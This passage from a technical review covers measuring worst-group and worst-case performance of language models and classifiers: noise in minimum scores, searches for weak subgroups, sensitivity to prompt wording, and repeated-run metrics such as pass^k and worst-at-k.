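To find the gain expected from chance, Marchenko and Somov redrew the test examples 4,000 times, using the same redrawn examples for all prompts. For each redraw, they subtracted each prompt's observed gain from its new gain, which leaves only noise around zero, and recorded the largest result. The average of these largest results is what the best prompt would appear to gain if no prompt were better than the original.

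On CivilComments, the best of 36 prompts raised the worst group's score by 1.9 points, less than the 2.7 points that the best of 36 would gain by chance on average. Accuracy on the worse of the two labels rose significantly with 14 prompts and fell significantly with 17, but no prompt significantly raised balanced accuracy over the whole test. The prompts mainly changed how often the model answered "toxic". Some may still have helped the worst group, because the interval around a single prompt's gain extended about 2.5 points either way, so the test could easily have missed a true gain of a point or two.

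The minimum was also unstable on CivilComments. For a typical prompt, the lowest-scoring group stayed lowest in only 47% of the redraws, compared with 91% on MultiNLI and 93% for the six languages. Several identities had similar scores, so small changes in the sample decided which one came last. Marchenko and Somov estimate that this made the minimum about 1.3 points too low on CivilComments, compared with about 0.1 points on the other two tasks.

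### When the minimum moves to another group

A worst-group gain can also be smaller than the gain of the group that needed help. Let $g_0$ be the group with the lowest score under the original prompt $S_0$, and let $W(S)$ be the lowest group score under a new prompt $S$. Since $W(S_0)=a_{g_0}(S_0)$ and $W(S)\le a_{g_0}(S)$,

$$W(S)-W(S_0)\;\le\; a_{g_0}(S)-a_{g_0}(S_0)$$

The left side is the worst-group gain, and the right side is the gain of the group that was worst at the start. They are equal only if that group is still the worst under the new prompt.

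In the six-language test, a prompt from the search program GEPA raised balanced accuracy on Amharic from 72.1% to 78.2%, a significant 6.1-point gain. German fell from 77.7% to 74.5% and replaced it as the lowest-scoring language, so the worst-group score rose by only 2.4 points, which was not significant. Even if German had stayed at 77.7%, the worst-group score could have risen by at most 5.6 points, the original gap between the two languages.

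The Amharic gain came from more than a change in strictness. The prompt caught 85% of toxic Amharic comments and wrongly flagged 29% of harmless ones, while the best one-line edit caught only 76% and wrongly flagged 30%. Choosing the worst group and measuring its gain on the same data exaggerates the gain slightly, because chance probably lowered the group's first score a little. Here the exaggeration was less than a twentieth of the gain, and the researchers had named Amharic as the likely worst language before collecting the data.

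Marchenko and Somov describe German's decline as within the noise. That is true after they correct for having tested six languages, but the uncorrected interval runs from a loss of 6.2 points to a loss of 0.2, so the prompt may well have made results slightly worse for German speakers. A second GEPA prompt raised Amharic by 5.5 points and the minimum by 3.4. Reporting both gains lets a company see that it has to choose between the first prompt, which helps Amharic speakers more, and the second, which gives the higher minimum.

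### How the number of groups affects significance

Marchenko and Somov then randomly assigned the MultiNLI examples to groups, reusing the answers they already had. With the whole test as one group, 17 of the 22 prompts found by search programs were significantly better than the original. With ten random groups, none were significantly better in a typical split, although the average size of the differences stayed the same.

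Splitting a test into ten equal groups makes the interval around each group's score about three times as wide as the interval around the overall score. Differences that are clear over the whole test can then become indistinguishable from noise. With the ten real genres, two gains remained significant. When the text was grouped only into spoken and written, nine gains remained significant among all 33 prompts.

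Splitting a fixed test set into more groups makes any improvement harder to confirm, and merging groups makes it easier, though neither changes how well the system serves anyone. A finding of "no significant worst-group gain" therefore means little without the number of groups and the width of the confidence intervals.

### Gains that belong to one model

Four prompts significantly helped the initially worst group on Gemma: two for Amharic and two for the MultiNLI genre "verbatim". Marchenko and Somov ran them unchanged on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B, whose accuracy with the original prompts was close to Gemma's. None of the gains carried over to either model. Both MultiNLI prompts made GPT-4o-mini significantly worse on that genre, and one of them also made Qwen significantly worse.

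Bad luck in choosing the prompts could explain a gain that shrinks towards zero on another model, but it could not explain a significant loss. The prompts probably compensated for mistakes specific to Gemma. All three models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may respond differently. Even so, a company that switches its filter to another model should measure the group scores again before assuming that a prompt written to help Amharic speakers still helps them.

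### Softer versions of the minimum

One way to reduce the noise is to use more than the single lowest group. Marchenko and Somov tried two such scores. The first is the average of the worst quarter of groups, which for eight identities means the lowest two. The second is a soft minimum, which includes every group but gives more influence to the low ones:

$$-\tau\log\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{g=1}^{K}e^{-a_g/\tau}\Big),\qquad \tau=0.1$$

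With this value of $\tau$, a group that scores 10 points lower than another has about 2.7 times as much influence. The researchers also tried moving the group scores towards their mean first.

To test how consistent each score was, they split every test set into random halves 100 times. They looked for pairs of prompts whose scores clearly differed on one half, then checked whether the difference went in the same direction on the other. The table shows how often it did.

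| Score | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Six languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 60% | 82% | 87% |
| Average of the worst quarter | 69% | 93% | Same as the minimum |
| Soft minimum | 87–89% | 97% | 92–94% |
| Average over groups | 89% | 97% | 95% |

On CivilComments, the soft-minimum scores ranked the prompts almost exactly as the ordinary average over groups did, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99. Their correlation with the plain minimum was only 0.60 to 0.69. Although the soft minimum looks far more dependable than the plain one, Marchenko and Somov conclude that smoothing does not solve the problem, because a score that behaves like the average shows little about the worst group.

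When the group scores are close together, the soft minimum is approximately the average minus the variance divided by $2\tau$. With $\tau = 10$ and a standard deviation of 5 points, the soft minimum is only 1.25 points below the average, so the ranking depends mostly on the average. A smaller $\tau$ would bring the score closer to the true minimum but would also make it noisier.

The case against averaging the worst-scoring quarter of groups is weaker. On MultiNLI, this average replicated better than the minimum and ranked the prompts in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.94. The prompts tended to move all genres in the same direction, so averaging a few genres lost little. With six languages, however, the worst quarter contains only one language, so the score is the minimum.

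### Seven checks and their limits

Marchenko and Somov recommend seven checks before anyone relies on a reported worst-group gain:

1. Calculate balanced accuracy and the accuracy on the worse label over the whole test, to see whether the prompts changed or improved anything before grouping.
2. Repeat the comparison with random groups, to see whether the real groups give a different result.
3. Compare the best gain with what chance would give the best of the same number of prompts.
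4. Redraw the test examples and count how often the worst group stays the worst.
5. Report the number of groups and the width of the intervals, and see whether the finding holds with another number of groups.
6. Report the gain of the initially worst group beside the worst-group gain.
7. Run the prompt on a second model.

The first six checks need only answers the developer already has. The seventh cost the researchers less than $2.50 per task. For a company with a single candidate prompt, the third check reduces to an ordinary significance test, and the sixth is probably the most useful.

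The evidence has limits. All three tasks are yes-or-no classifications with equal numbers of each label, and the six-language test had only nine prompts from search programs. The worst group was markedly unstable only on CivilComments, although GPT-4o-mini was also unstable there. The finding about switching models rests on four gains. Marchenko and Somov also wrote down 18 predictions before their follow-up experiments. Five held, four held in part and nine failed. For example, they expected the worst genre on MultiNLI to change for at least eight of the 22 prompts, but it never did. The checks are worth running each time because even people who have studied these scores closely can't easily predict how they will behave on a new dataset.

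### Choosing system prompts by their worst group

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Equitable System-Prompt Selection via Constrained Mixed-Strategy GroupDRO*, used the worst-group idea to choose among 55 system prompts, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before every conversation. They tested five language models on medical and personal-finance questions. For finance, they wrote each question in 24 ways by varying the language, signs of financial knowledge, the user's assets and whether the user sounded direct, confused or misinformed. Another model rated each answer for diluted information, completeness and practical usefulness, with lower ratings better. The 24 groups and three measures gave 72 combinations.

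Instead of choosing one prompt, their method gives prompt $i$ a weight $w_i$ and solves

$$\min_w\;\max_{m,g}\;\sum_i w_i L^m_{i,g}\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \bar L(w)\le 1.005\,\bar L_{\text{best}}$$

where $L^m_{i,g}$ is the average rating of prompt $i$ for group $g$ on measure $m$. The constraint keeps the overall average, $\bar L(w)$, within 0.5% of that of the prompt with the best average. The weights sum to one, and a service could apply them by drawing a prompt at random for each question. The solutions used between two and six prompts, because different prompts helped different groups.

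Xu and colleagues chose the mixture's weights on 20 questions per subject and tested them on 40 others. Compared with using no system prompt, the mixture improved the worst rating by 13.7% on average over the ten combinations of model and subject. But their published results imply that the prompt with the best average rating already improved it by about 12.2%. The single prompt with the best worst-case rating on the first 20 questions improved it by 12.3%. On the new questions, its worst rating was better than that of the best-average prompt in three of the ten settings, worse in four and the same in three. The choice of this prompt seems to have depended as much on luck as on quality, because it was based on the most extreme of 72 noisy ratings.

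The mixture beat the best-average prompt on the worst rating in eight of ten settings, and on the average of the worst quarter in all ten. Some of that advantage may come from averaging. A mixture's rating combines answers to several prompts, so it is less noisy, and with less noise the worst of 72 ratings tends to be less extreme even if nobody gets better answers.

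## Groups that nobody named in advance

A worst-group score covers only the groups on the evaluator's list. The company's filter could do well on every listed dialect and topic but fail on one dialect when the topic is religion, or on sarcasm, which nobody thought to list. Researchers have responded by estimating the worst error over all large enough subpopulations at once and writing software that searches test results for weak groups.

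### Combinations of attributes

Scores for single attributes can completely hide a failure on combinations of attributes. Suppose comments are either short or long, and either mention a religion or don't, with all four combinations equally common. The filter gets 98% right on short comments that mention a religion and on long comments that don't, and 82% right on the other two combinations. It then scores 90% on short comments, on long ones, on those that mention a religion and on those that don't. Li and colleagues give a real example from software that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. The software's errors varied across combinations of age and race in ways that separate scores for age and race didn't show.

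An evaluator who tries to score every combination of attributes soon runs out of examples. Five attributes with four values each give $4^5 = 1{,}024$ combinations, or cells. A test set of 10,000 comments would have fewer than ten per cell even if they were spread evenly. Tiwari and colleagues recommended 300 per group, which would take over 300,000 comments for the cells alone. A failure may also depend on only some of the attributes, and including groups such as "misspelled comments in the minority dialect, on any topic" brings the total to 3,124.

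### The worst subpopulation of a given size

Li and colleagues do without a list of groups. The evaluator chooses a set of attributes $Z$, such as dialect, topic and length, and the smallest share $\alpha$ of the population that should count. The worst-case loss is then

$$W_\alpha=\sup_{Q}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim Q}\big[\mu(Z)\big],\qquad \mu(z)=\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}\mid Z=z]$$

where $Q$ ranges over every subpopulation that differs from the rest only in $Z$ and makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the whole. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, $\mu(z)$ is the error rate among comments with attributes $z$. To build the worst subpopulation, one takes the comments with the highest $\mu$ until they make up a share $\alpha$. $W_\alpha$ is the average of $\mu$ over them. Investors use the same quantity, under the name conditional value-at-risk, to describe their average loss in the worst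 outcomes.

Suppose the chosen attributes divide the comments into four cells.

| Cell | Share of comments | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 40% |
| B | 15% | 20% |
| C | 30% | 10% |
| D | 50% | 4% |

The filter's overall error rate is 10%. The worst fifth of the comments consists of cells A and B, with an error rate of (5 × 40 + 15 × 20) / 20 = 25%. The worst tenth consists of cell A and a third of cell B, with an error rate of 30%.

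Nobody would name a third of cell B as a group. Among groups that consist of whole cells and have at least a 10% share, the highest error rate is 25%, so the 30% figure is pessimistic. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may be too conservative when the attributes have a natural structure that rules out such subpopulations.

An evaluator who can't settle on a value of $\alpha$ can start from the highest acceptable loss instead. The certificate of robustness, $\alpha^*$, is the smallest share at which the worst-case loss is still acceptable. If the company accepts error rates up to 20%, the certificate in this example is 30%, because cells A and B plus a third of cell C have a combined error rate of exactly 20%. Every subpopulation of at least that size, as defined by the chosen attributes, then has an error rate of at most 20%. A smaller certificate is better, and 30% is weak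 because it gives no guarantee for a dialect with a 4% share. If the company accepted error rates up to 30%, the certificate would fall to 10%.

### Estimating the worst case

The evaluator never observes $\mu$, only whether the filter got each comment right. Picking the worst fifth directly from these results would gather all the mistakes into one subpopulation. With 10% errors overall, its error rate would be 50% however evenly the filter treated everyone. Li and colleagues therefore use two stages:

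1. On one part of the test set, train a model to predict the loss from the chosen attributes.
2. On the rest, rank the examples by predicted loss and average over the worst share $\alpha$.

The two parts then swap roles, and the evaluator averages the results. The 2021 version averaged the predicted losses. The 2024 revision adds the average difference between actual and predicted losses in the selected share, much as prediction-powered inference corrects a cheap judge. The result is roughly the filter's actual error rate on the comments with the highest predicted losses, measured on comments not used to train the model that made the predictions.

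The certificate is therefore only as reliable as the prediction. If the model misses a weak group, the fifth it selects isn't the worst, and the filter looks more robust than it is. In the example, a model that had learned nothing would select a random fifth, and the result would be 10% instead of 25%. The error bounds that Li and colleagues prove grow with the model's prediction error and in proportion to $1/\alpha$, so the method is least dependable for small subpopulations.

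The choice of attributes matters just as much. If nobody recorded sarcasm, and sarcastic comments are spread evenly over dialects, topics and lengths, the estimate can't reveal a failure on them. If the attributes are detailed enough to identify every comment, the estimate returns to the 50% figure, which follows from the aggregate score alone.

Li and colleagues tried the method on records of 4,788 warfarin patients. They set $\alpha$ at 5% because the least represented race among patients aged 50 or over made up about that share. A simple linear model did about as well in the worst 5% as three alternatives, including more complex ones, which supported choosing the simple model. But for all four models, the worst-case loss was up to six times the average.

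They also compared four models that classify land use in satellite images, with accuracies of 59% to 61% on images taken up to 2013. A model built on CLIP, a network trained on images and captions, had a much better worst-case loss than the model with the best average loss. On images from 2016 to 2018, the CLIP-based model was the most accurate, at 56% against 51% to 53% for the others. It was also the most accurate on African images, at 38% against 31% to 33%. Choosing by worst-case loss would thus have selected the best model without using any later images. But this was one choice among four models, the researchers had included the CLIP-based one because earlier work had found it robust, and neither dataset consists of text.

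### Searching for weak groups

Software can also look for weak groups without anyone recording attributes first. One approach is to cluster the test examples and look for clusters with many errors. In *FailureScope*, Saban (2026) clustered 1,253 hard questions from six benchmarks, mainly by which of 18 models had failed each one. A language model then labelled each of the 25 clusters after reading five typical questions from it. Most clusters mixed questions from several benchmarks, so the benchmarks' own categories would not have revealed them.

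Another approach starts with a language model's descriptions of possible groups. TextDiff, a 2022 method, has a model read samples of failed and solved questions and suggest what distinguishes them. QualEval has a model list the skills a benchmark requires, assigns the questions to those skills and reports the skills with the lowest scores. The evaluator must choose the number of skills in advance, so the groups may be too broad or too narrow.

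Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, addressed this by building a tree of skills from the test questions:

1. A language model describes the skill that each question requires, without mentioning the question's details.
2. An embedding model turns each description into a list of numbers, so that similar skills lie close together.
3. A clustering program splits the questions into groups, then splits each group again, down to single questions.
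4. A language model describes each group by summarising the skills of its subgroups.

The program then works down from the top and tests whether accuracy in each group is significantly below a chosen threshold. It reports a group only if all its sufficiently large subgroups are also weak. Otherwise it moves down to the subgroups, so that it doesn't report all of algebra as weak when the problem is with abstract algebra. On MATH, a set of competition problems, GPT-4o mini solved 75.1% of the problems about combinations and arrangements but only 49.1% of those about geometry with trigonometry.

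A model's low score on a group can also reflect a fault in the test. When Zeng and colleagues applied their method to votes from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models in a group about sensitive communication. Many of the requests in that group were toxic, and voters had preferred models that complied over models that refused.

*CRAFT* (Gupta, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one of two successors that changed how the tree is built, clusters grading criteria instead of whole questions, because an answer can cite the right law and still apply it wrongly. It considers only groups with more than 30 criteria. With 30 independent criteria and a 50% pass rate, the margin of error would be 18 points. The real margin may be wider, because each question in the data has about 17 or 18 criteria, and criteria from the same question may not be independent.

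*TIDE* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the models' results to build its tree. At each step, a language model reads the questions and proposes several ways to divide them. The program keeps the division that makes each model's results most uniform within the groups and the differences between models largest, with a penalty for very unequal group sizes. EvalTree uses the results only after building its tree, so it may group questions that look similar but differ greatly in difficulty.

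These trees describe what a question requires, not who wrote it. A company could use one to discover that its filter fails on sarcasm, but it would still have to find out whether some users are sarcastic more often than others.

### How often discovered groups hold up

The most direct test so far comes from image recognition. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) ran two clustering tools, Domino and PlaneSpot, on the results of a model that detects objects in photographs. They showed 20 images from each cluster to computer science students, who described where the model seemed to fail. The researchers then gathered images that fitted each description and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 points below its overall accuracy on that type of object.

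They found enough images to test 136 descriptions, and 70 (51%) were correct. The figure was 73% for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% when students saw a random selection of errors. Only Domino clearly beat the random selection. The matching images seem to have come from the collection the tools had searched, so new images might have confirmed fewer descriptions.

Descriptions of clusters that were easy to describe were no more likely to be correct. Of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions based on the two tools. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the tools select high-error images within a group. For example, a cluster might show a dozen snowy photographs in which the model missed a train but leave out those in which it found one. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) therefore treats such clusters as hypotheses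 and tests them by collecting all the examples that fit a description.

Chen and colleagues tested five language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 3,000 questions from each of four benchmarks. They used half the questions to find weak groups and the other half to check them. The table averages their published results over the 20 combinations of model and benchmark. The drop is how far accuracy in the weak group fell below the model's overall accuracy. The rank correlation shows how closely the order of the weak groups, from worst to least bad, matched between the two halves.

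| Method | Average drop | Drop of at least 5 points | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextDiff | 1.5 points | 1 of 20 | 0.6 |
| QualEval | 1.8 points | 2 of 20 | 0.3 |
| SkillVerse, a tree built from critiques of answers | 1.0 points | 0 of 19 | 0.2 |
| EvalTree | 5.9 points | 6 of 20 | 0.4 |
| TIDE | 12.9 points | 15 of 20 | 0.9 |

Most of the weak groups that the older methods found were barely weaker than average. Both EvalTree and TIDE had their largest average drops on BBH, a collection of separate reasoning tasks, where an evaluator could have started from the task names. TIDE's developers ran this comparison. Zeng and colleagues had earlier reported better results for EvalTree, with accuracy on new questions from the weak groups generally below the chosen threshold, even on a different mathematics benchmark.

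The rank correlation means little without the drop. When Chen and colleagues chose among the proposed divisions at random, the correlation was still 0.93, but the drop shrank from 13.6 points to 1.5. Some of their most striking examples also rest on few questions. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were one point apart on a benchmark of academic questions, but on anatomy they scored 61.9% and 81.0%, a gap of 19.1 points. Those scores match 13 and 17 correct answers out of 21.

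Saban tested the clusters of hard questions on new models instead of new questions. Saban left out one model at a time, rebuilt the clusters, and used the most similar remaining model to predict which clusters the left-out model would mostly fail. Given one cluster that the model mostly failed and one that it didn't, the prediction ranked them correctly 88% of the time, compared with 74% for a majority vote of the other models. Weaknesses therefore carry over between models to some extent, but the test doesn't show that a cluster's label would pick out new questions that are equally hard.

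The evidence for CRAFT is more indirect. Gupta and colleagues generated training data for the weak skills they had found, fine-tuned four small models on it and tested them on 13 other benchmarks. In finance, all four models did better on average than with data based on EvalTree's groups or on random questions. In law, three of the four did. The weak groups were useful for choosing training data, but the experiment didn't measure how many of them were real.

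### A search always finds something

Searching many groups produces false alarms, as with the 172 slices in the Robustness Gym session. If the filter is 90% accurate in each of the 1,024 cells and the evaluator has ten comments per cell, about 13 cells will score 60% or less by chance. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) warns of this problem with its own search tool. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, call finding some disparity among many groups "hardly surprising". EvalTree doesn't correct for the number of groups it tests, so users have to allow for this by choosing a stricter threshold.

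The simplest remedy is again to retest the suspicious groups on new examples, for instance by collecting 40 new comments for each of the ten worst cells. If the filter's true accuracy on a cell is 90%, it will make ten or more mistakes there only about one time in 200. So if all ten cells are false alarms, there is roughly a 5% chance that at least one will reach ten mistakes. If the true accuracy on a cell is 60%, the filter will make at least ten mistakes about 98% of the time. The correction now covers ten groups instead of 1,024, and the evaluator can oversample comments from those groups. The new comments must represent each group as a whole, not just the comments that resemble the original failures.

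When new data are unavailable, the evaluator can correct for having searched many groups. Cherian and Candès calculate bounds that hold for all groups at once, and they also offer a less strict method that limits the expected proportion of false alarms among flagged groups. They applied the second method to COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, using records of 6,781 people. Among 58 groups based on race, gender and age, they looked for false-positive rates more than 5 points above average, with the expected proportion of false alarms kept at 10%. Such corrections make problems in small groups harder to detect, which is a good reason to collect new examples where possible.

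Fresh data can confirm that a model fails on the groups a search found, but it can't show that the search found every such group. If the company confirms that its filter fails on sarcastic comments about religion, it can add that group to its named list. It will still need to search again after each update, because the new version may fail on other groups.

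## The worst wording and the worst run

A comment filter returns one label, which is either right or wrong. A chatbot is harder to score, because users can word the same request in many ways and the system may answer differently each time. In 2021, Tan and colleagues left raw language models out of their framework because it was unclear how to measure their performance, and therefore their worst case. Researchers have since proposed either rewording a request and keeping the lowest score, or repeating it unchanged and measuring how often every attempt succeeds.

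### Worst-prompt performance

Cao and colleagues define worst-prompt performance as a model's lowest score across wordings of a request that have the same meaning and are equally fluent. They average these lowest scores over all requests. The general reliability test does the same, but with variants that differ in a single linguistic attribute, while a paraphrase usually changes several.

The 2024 benchmark RobustAlpacaEval starts from a shortened version of AlpacaEval, a collection of varied requests to chatbots. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each request, and people checked and corrected every one. Requests such as writing a story have no single right answer, so GPT-4 Turbo compared each of the tested model's answers with its own and estimated the probability that the tested model's answer was better. A score of 50% means the two models did equally well.

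| Model | Original wording | Average wording | Worst wording | Best wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 32.2% | 29.2% | 9.4% | 54.9% |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 29.6% | 31.0% | 8.7% | 62.4% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 27.5% | 24.0% | 4.8% | 52.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 25.6% | 19.5% | 5.4% | 43.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 24.6% | 21.8% | 4.2% | 45.3% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 17.5% | 20.0% | 5.4% | 39.9% |
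| Gemma-1.1-2B | 16.3% | 15.3% | 4.4% | 36.6% |

Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.38% on the worst wording of each request and 54.86% on the best, a difference of 45.48 points. It was slightly ahead of GPT-4 Turbo with the best wordings but almost always lost with the worst. Both models are now obsolete.

As with spelling variants, the worst score depends on how many wordings the evaluator tries. Llama-2-70B-chat's fell from 21.0% with two wordings to 14.0% with five, 9.9% with ten and 9.4% with eleven. Cao and colleagues consider ten paraphrases enough, and the decline had slowed by then, but fifty would presumably have given an even lower score.

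They also conclude that larger models are no more robust, because scores varied slightly more across wordings for the 70B Llama than for the 7B one. This evidence is weak because scores can't fall below zero, so a model that usually loses has less room to vary. The larger model's worst score was also almost twice the smaller model's.

### Why nobody could predict the worst wording

Cao and colleagues found hardly any wordings that were bad for every model, so developers can't rely on detecting and rewriting such wordings. The same wording was the worst for all three Llama models on 2% of requests, and for both Gemma models on 13%. With eleven wordings, chance alone would give about 1% and 9%. Across all seven models, the overlap was close to zero.

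The models' rankings of the wordings agreed little better. Cao and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1, and got 0.24 for all the models, 0.44 for the Llama family and 0.55 for the Gemma family. The agreement within families seems weaker than "moderate", as they describe it, because W for unrelated rankings averages one divided by the number of models. The two Gemma models would therefore average 0.50 by chance. The three values of W correspond to average correlations of only 0.11, 0.16 and 0.10 between pairs of models.

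Access to the model itself didn't help much either. Cao and colleagues tried several possible predictors:

- Perplexity, which measures how unexpected a model finds a text, was about as likely to go with better answers as with worse ones.
- A small network trained on the model's internal activity picked the better of two wordings about half the time, which is no better than guessing.
- When asked which of two wordings would help them answer better, the Llama models and ChatGPT chose correctly 50% to 53% of the time. Given only the best and worst wordings of each request, Llama-2-70B-chat reached 59%.

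Part of the reason may be that there was often nothing to predict. Suppose a model answers a request well 90% of the time, however it is worded. If an evaluator tries eleven wordings once each, at least one will look bad by chance 69% of the time. To separate the effect of wording from chance, the evaluator has to run each wording several times. Romanou and colleagues ran each version once in *Brittlebench*, so they treat their estimate of the variation due to wording as an upper limit.

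Cao and colleagues also tried to raise the worst score. Having the models rewrite requests into wording meant to suit them lowered the Llama models' average score by 10 to 14 points. A voting method that averages the model's next-word probabilities over all eleven wordings to produce a single answer worked better. It raised Llama-2-70B-chat's worst score from 9.4% to 31.4%, but mainly because there was only one answer per request to score. The model's average rose by 2.2 points, while the 13B model's fell by 6.7. A real service would also have to generate the paraphrases from whatever the user wrote, so two users who worded the same request differently could still get different answers. Each answer would also take several times as much computing.

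### Wording and newer models

Paraphrasing usually has little effect on newer models' average scores. In *Brittlebench*, the most harmful of three kinds of paraphrase lowered average accuracy across six multiple-choice benchmarks by 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.7 points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Romanou and colleagues note that GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions easier by standardising their language.

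Answers to individual questions are less stable. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) paraphrased questions from four benchmarks and tested 13 models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4.1 scored 94.0% with the original wording and averaged 89.7% over all wordings. But for 15% of the problems, its answers differed between wordings. These figures imply that it answered between 79% and 85% of the problems correctly in every wording.

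Some of that loss may come from paraphrases that changed the problem. On GSM8K, all 13 models, from the tiny Qwen-3 0.6B to GPT-4.1, lost between 3.3 and 6.4 points on average. Such similar losses would make sense if a few percent of the paraphrases had this flaw. People who checked about 1,250 paraphrases across the four benchmarks agreed 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the benchmark, that the paraphrase had exactly the same meaning as the original question.

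*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger losses for eight small and medium-sized open models. Its rewrites also add a persona, reorder information or turn a problem into a series of questions. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 93.4% on the original GSM8K problems, but answered every version correctly for only 38.2% of them. It answered at least one version correctly for 99.2%.

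The 38.2% score is less bad than it sounds, because the study used about 20 rewrites per problem overall. A model with a 95% chance of answering each version correctly would get a similar score if its errors were independent. The rewrites themselves may be less reliable than they should be, since a language model checked them and Thakur and colleagues did not measure how often it agreed with people. In their main example, Phi-4 replies that it has too little information to add up the thickness of four books. In the original problem, the third book is 5 mm thinner than the second, but the rewrite, at least in the shortened form they print, asks how much thinner it is. If the full version also leaves out the number, Phi-4's reply was correct.

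Using other models to write, check and grade the rewrites reduced the average loss from 45.9 points to as little as 34.0. Thakur and colleagues also found that the kinds of rewriting that caused the largest losses were largely the same across models. This doesn't contradict Cao and colleagues, who compared individual paraphrases rather than kinds of rewriting. But the similarity across models could also arise if some kinds of rewriting spoiled the question more often than others.

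Human checking doesn't remove the problem. *TrustDABench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changed the form of spreadsheets and other data files rather than the wording of questions, for example by reordering columns or splitting one table into several. Experts confirmed that each question still had the same answer. Claude Sonnet 5, the most stable of eight models, failed on 9.1% of the altered versions of questions it had originally solved. Because the measure leaves out questions the model got wrong the first time, some of these failures would probably also have occurred in a rerun with the unchanged files.

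### How rigid scoring exaggerates sensitivity

An evaluator can also mistake a change in the phrasing of a model's answer for a change in its correctness. Many benchmarks score a model by searching its output for an answer in a fixed format, or by comparing the probabilities it assigns to the listed options. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the reported prompt sensitivity came from such scoring in *Flaw or Artifact?*. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates that varied the instructions and the answer format but not the questions.

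On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Google's Gemma 2 scored from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt template when the researchers compared option probabilities, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another model read Gemma's written answers and judged whether they were right, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The ranking of four open models also became more stable, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On a mathematics benchmark, software that recognised equivalent expressions gave similarly stable results without a model judge.

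Hua and colleagues' conclusion that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of evaluation holds for average scores, but their own human grading shows that individual answers still changed. For each benchmark, people graded one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. Overall, 27% of the questions had at least one right and one wrong answer, and the figure was 48% on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Gemma 2's average on ARC-Challenge hardly moved, yet 14% of the graded questions changed between right and wrong, so gains and losses must have largely cancelled out. An evaluator who wants a worst-wording score therefore needs both a flexible grader and results for each question.

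### Succeeding on every attempt

Repeated runs matter most for agents, which may handle the same kind of request thousands of times. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on customer-service tasks such as exchanging an order or changing a flight. GPT-4 played the customer. The agent could look up and change records, and had to follow a written policy. An attempt succeeded if the final database matched the only correct result and the agent had told the customer everything required.

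Their measure, pass^k (read "pass hat k"), is the chance that $k$ independent attempts at a task all succeed, averaged over tasks. If an agent succeeds in $c_t$ of $n$ attempts at task $t$, and there are $T$ tasks, the estimate is

$$\text{pass}^k=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\binom{c_t}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

This is the formula used earlier for the chance that $k$ spelling variants all pass. Raising the observed success rate to the power $k$ instead would give too high a result on average. For an agent that succeeds in six of eight attempts, the formula gives a 54% chance that two attempts both succeed, while squaring 75% gives 56%.

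Suppose one agent always solves the same 90% of tasks and always fails the rest, while another has a 90% chance of solving each task on every attempt. Both average 90%, but pass^8 is 90% for the first and $0.9^8$, or 43%, for the second.

The agent with the lower pass^8 is sometimes the better choice. The consistent agent fails the same 10% of tasks every time, so a customer with one of those tasks will never get help from it. With the erratic agent, a second attempt raises the chance of at least one success to 99%. Retrying is useful when the user can easily tell whether an attempt worked, as with a program that either runs or doesn't, but much less useful after a wrong refund. The consistent agent's failures are also easier to manage, because the company can identify those tasks and send them to a person.

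In 2024, GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks in τ-bench on a single attempt, but its pass^8, the average chance of solving a task on all of eight attempts, was about 25%. Pass^8 would have been about 2% if the model had had a 61% chance of solving every task, and 61% if it had always solved the same tasks. It must therefore have solved some tasks reliably and others only some of the time.

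### The lowest of k answers

Pass^k requires each answer to clearly succeed or fail, which an answer to a medical question may not do. HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of health conversations, instead uses worst-at-k, the expected lowest score among $k$ answers to the same question. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that HealthBench has 5,000 conversations and detailed grading criteria developed with 262 physicians. It also reports that leading models' average scores doubled within a year, but that their worst-case scores were still about a third lower than their averages.

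To estimate worst-at-k, an evaluator collects $n$ answers to a question and sorts their scores from lowest to highest, $s_{(1)}\le\dots\le s_{(n)}$. The average minimum over all possible sets of $k$ answers is

$$\text{worst-at-}k=\sum_{i=1}^{n-k+1}s_{(i)}\,\binom{n-i}{k-1}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The evaluator then averages this over the questions. For example, four answers to one question with scores of 30, 80, 80 and 90 average 70. Three of the six possible pairs have a minimum of 30 and the other three have a minimum of 80, so worst-at-2 is 55. Worst-at-4 is 30. If every score is either 0 or 1, worst-at-k equals pass^k.

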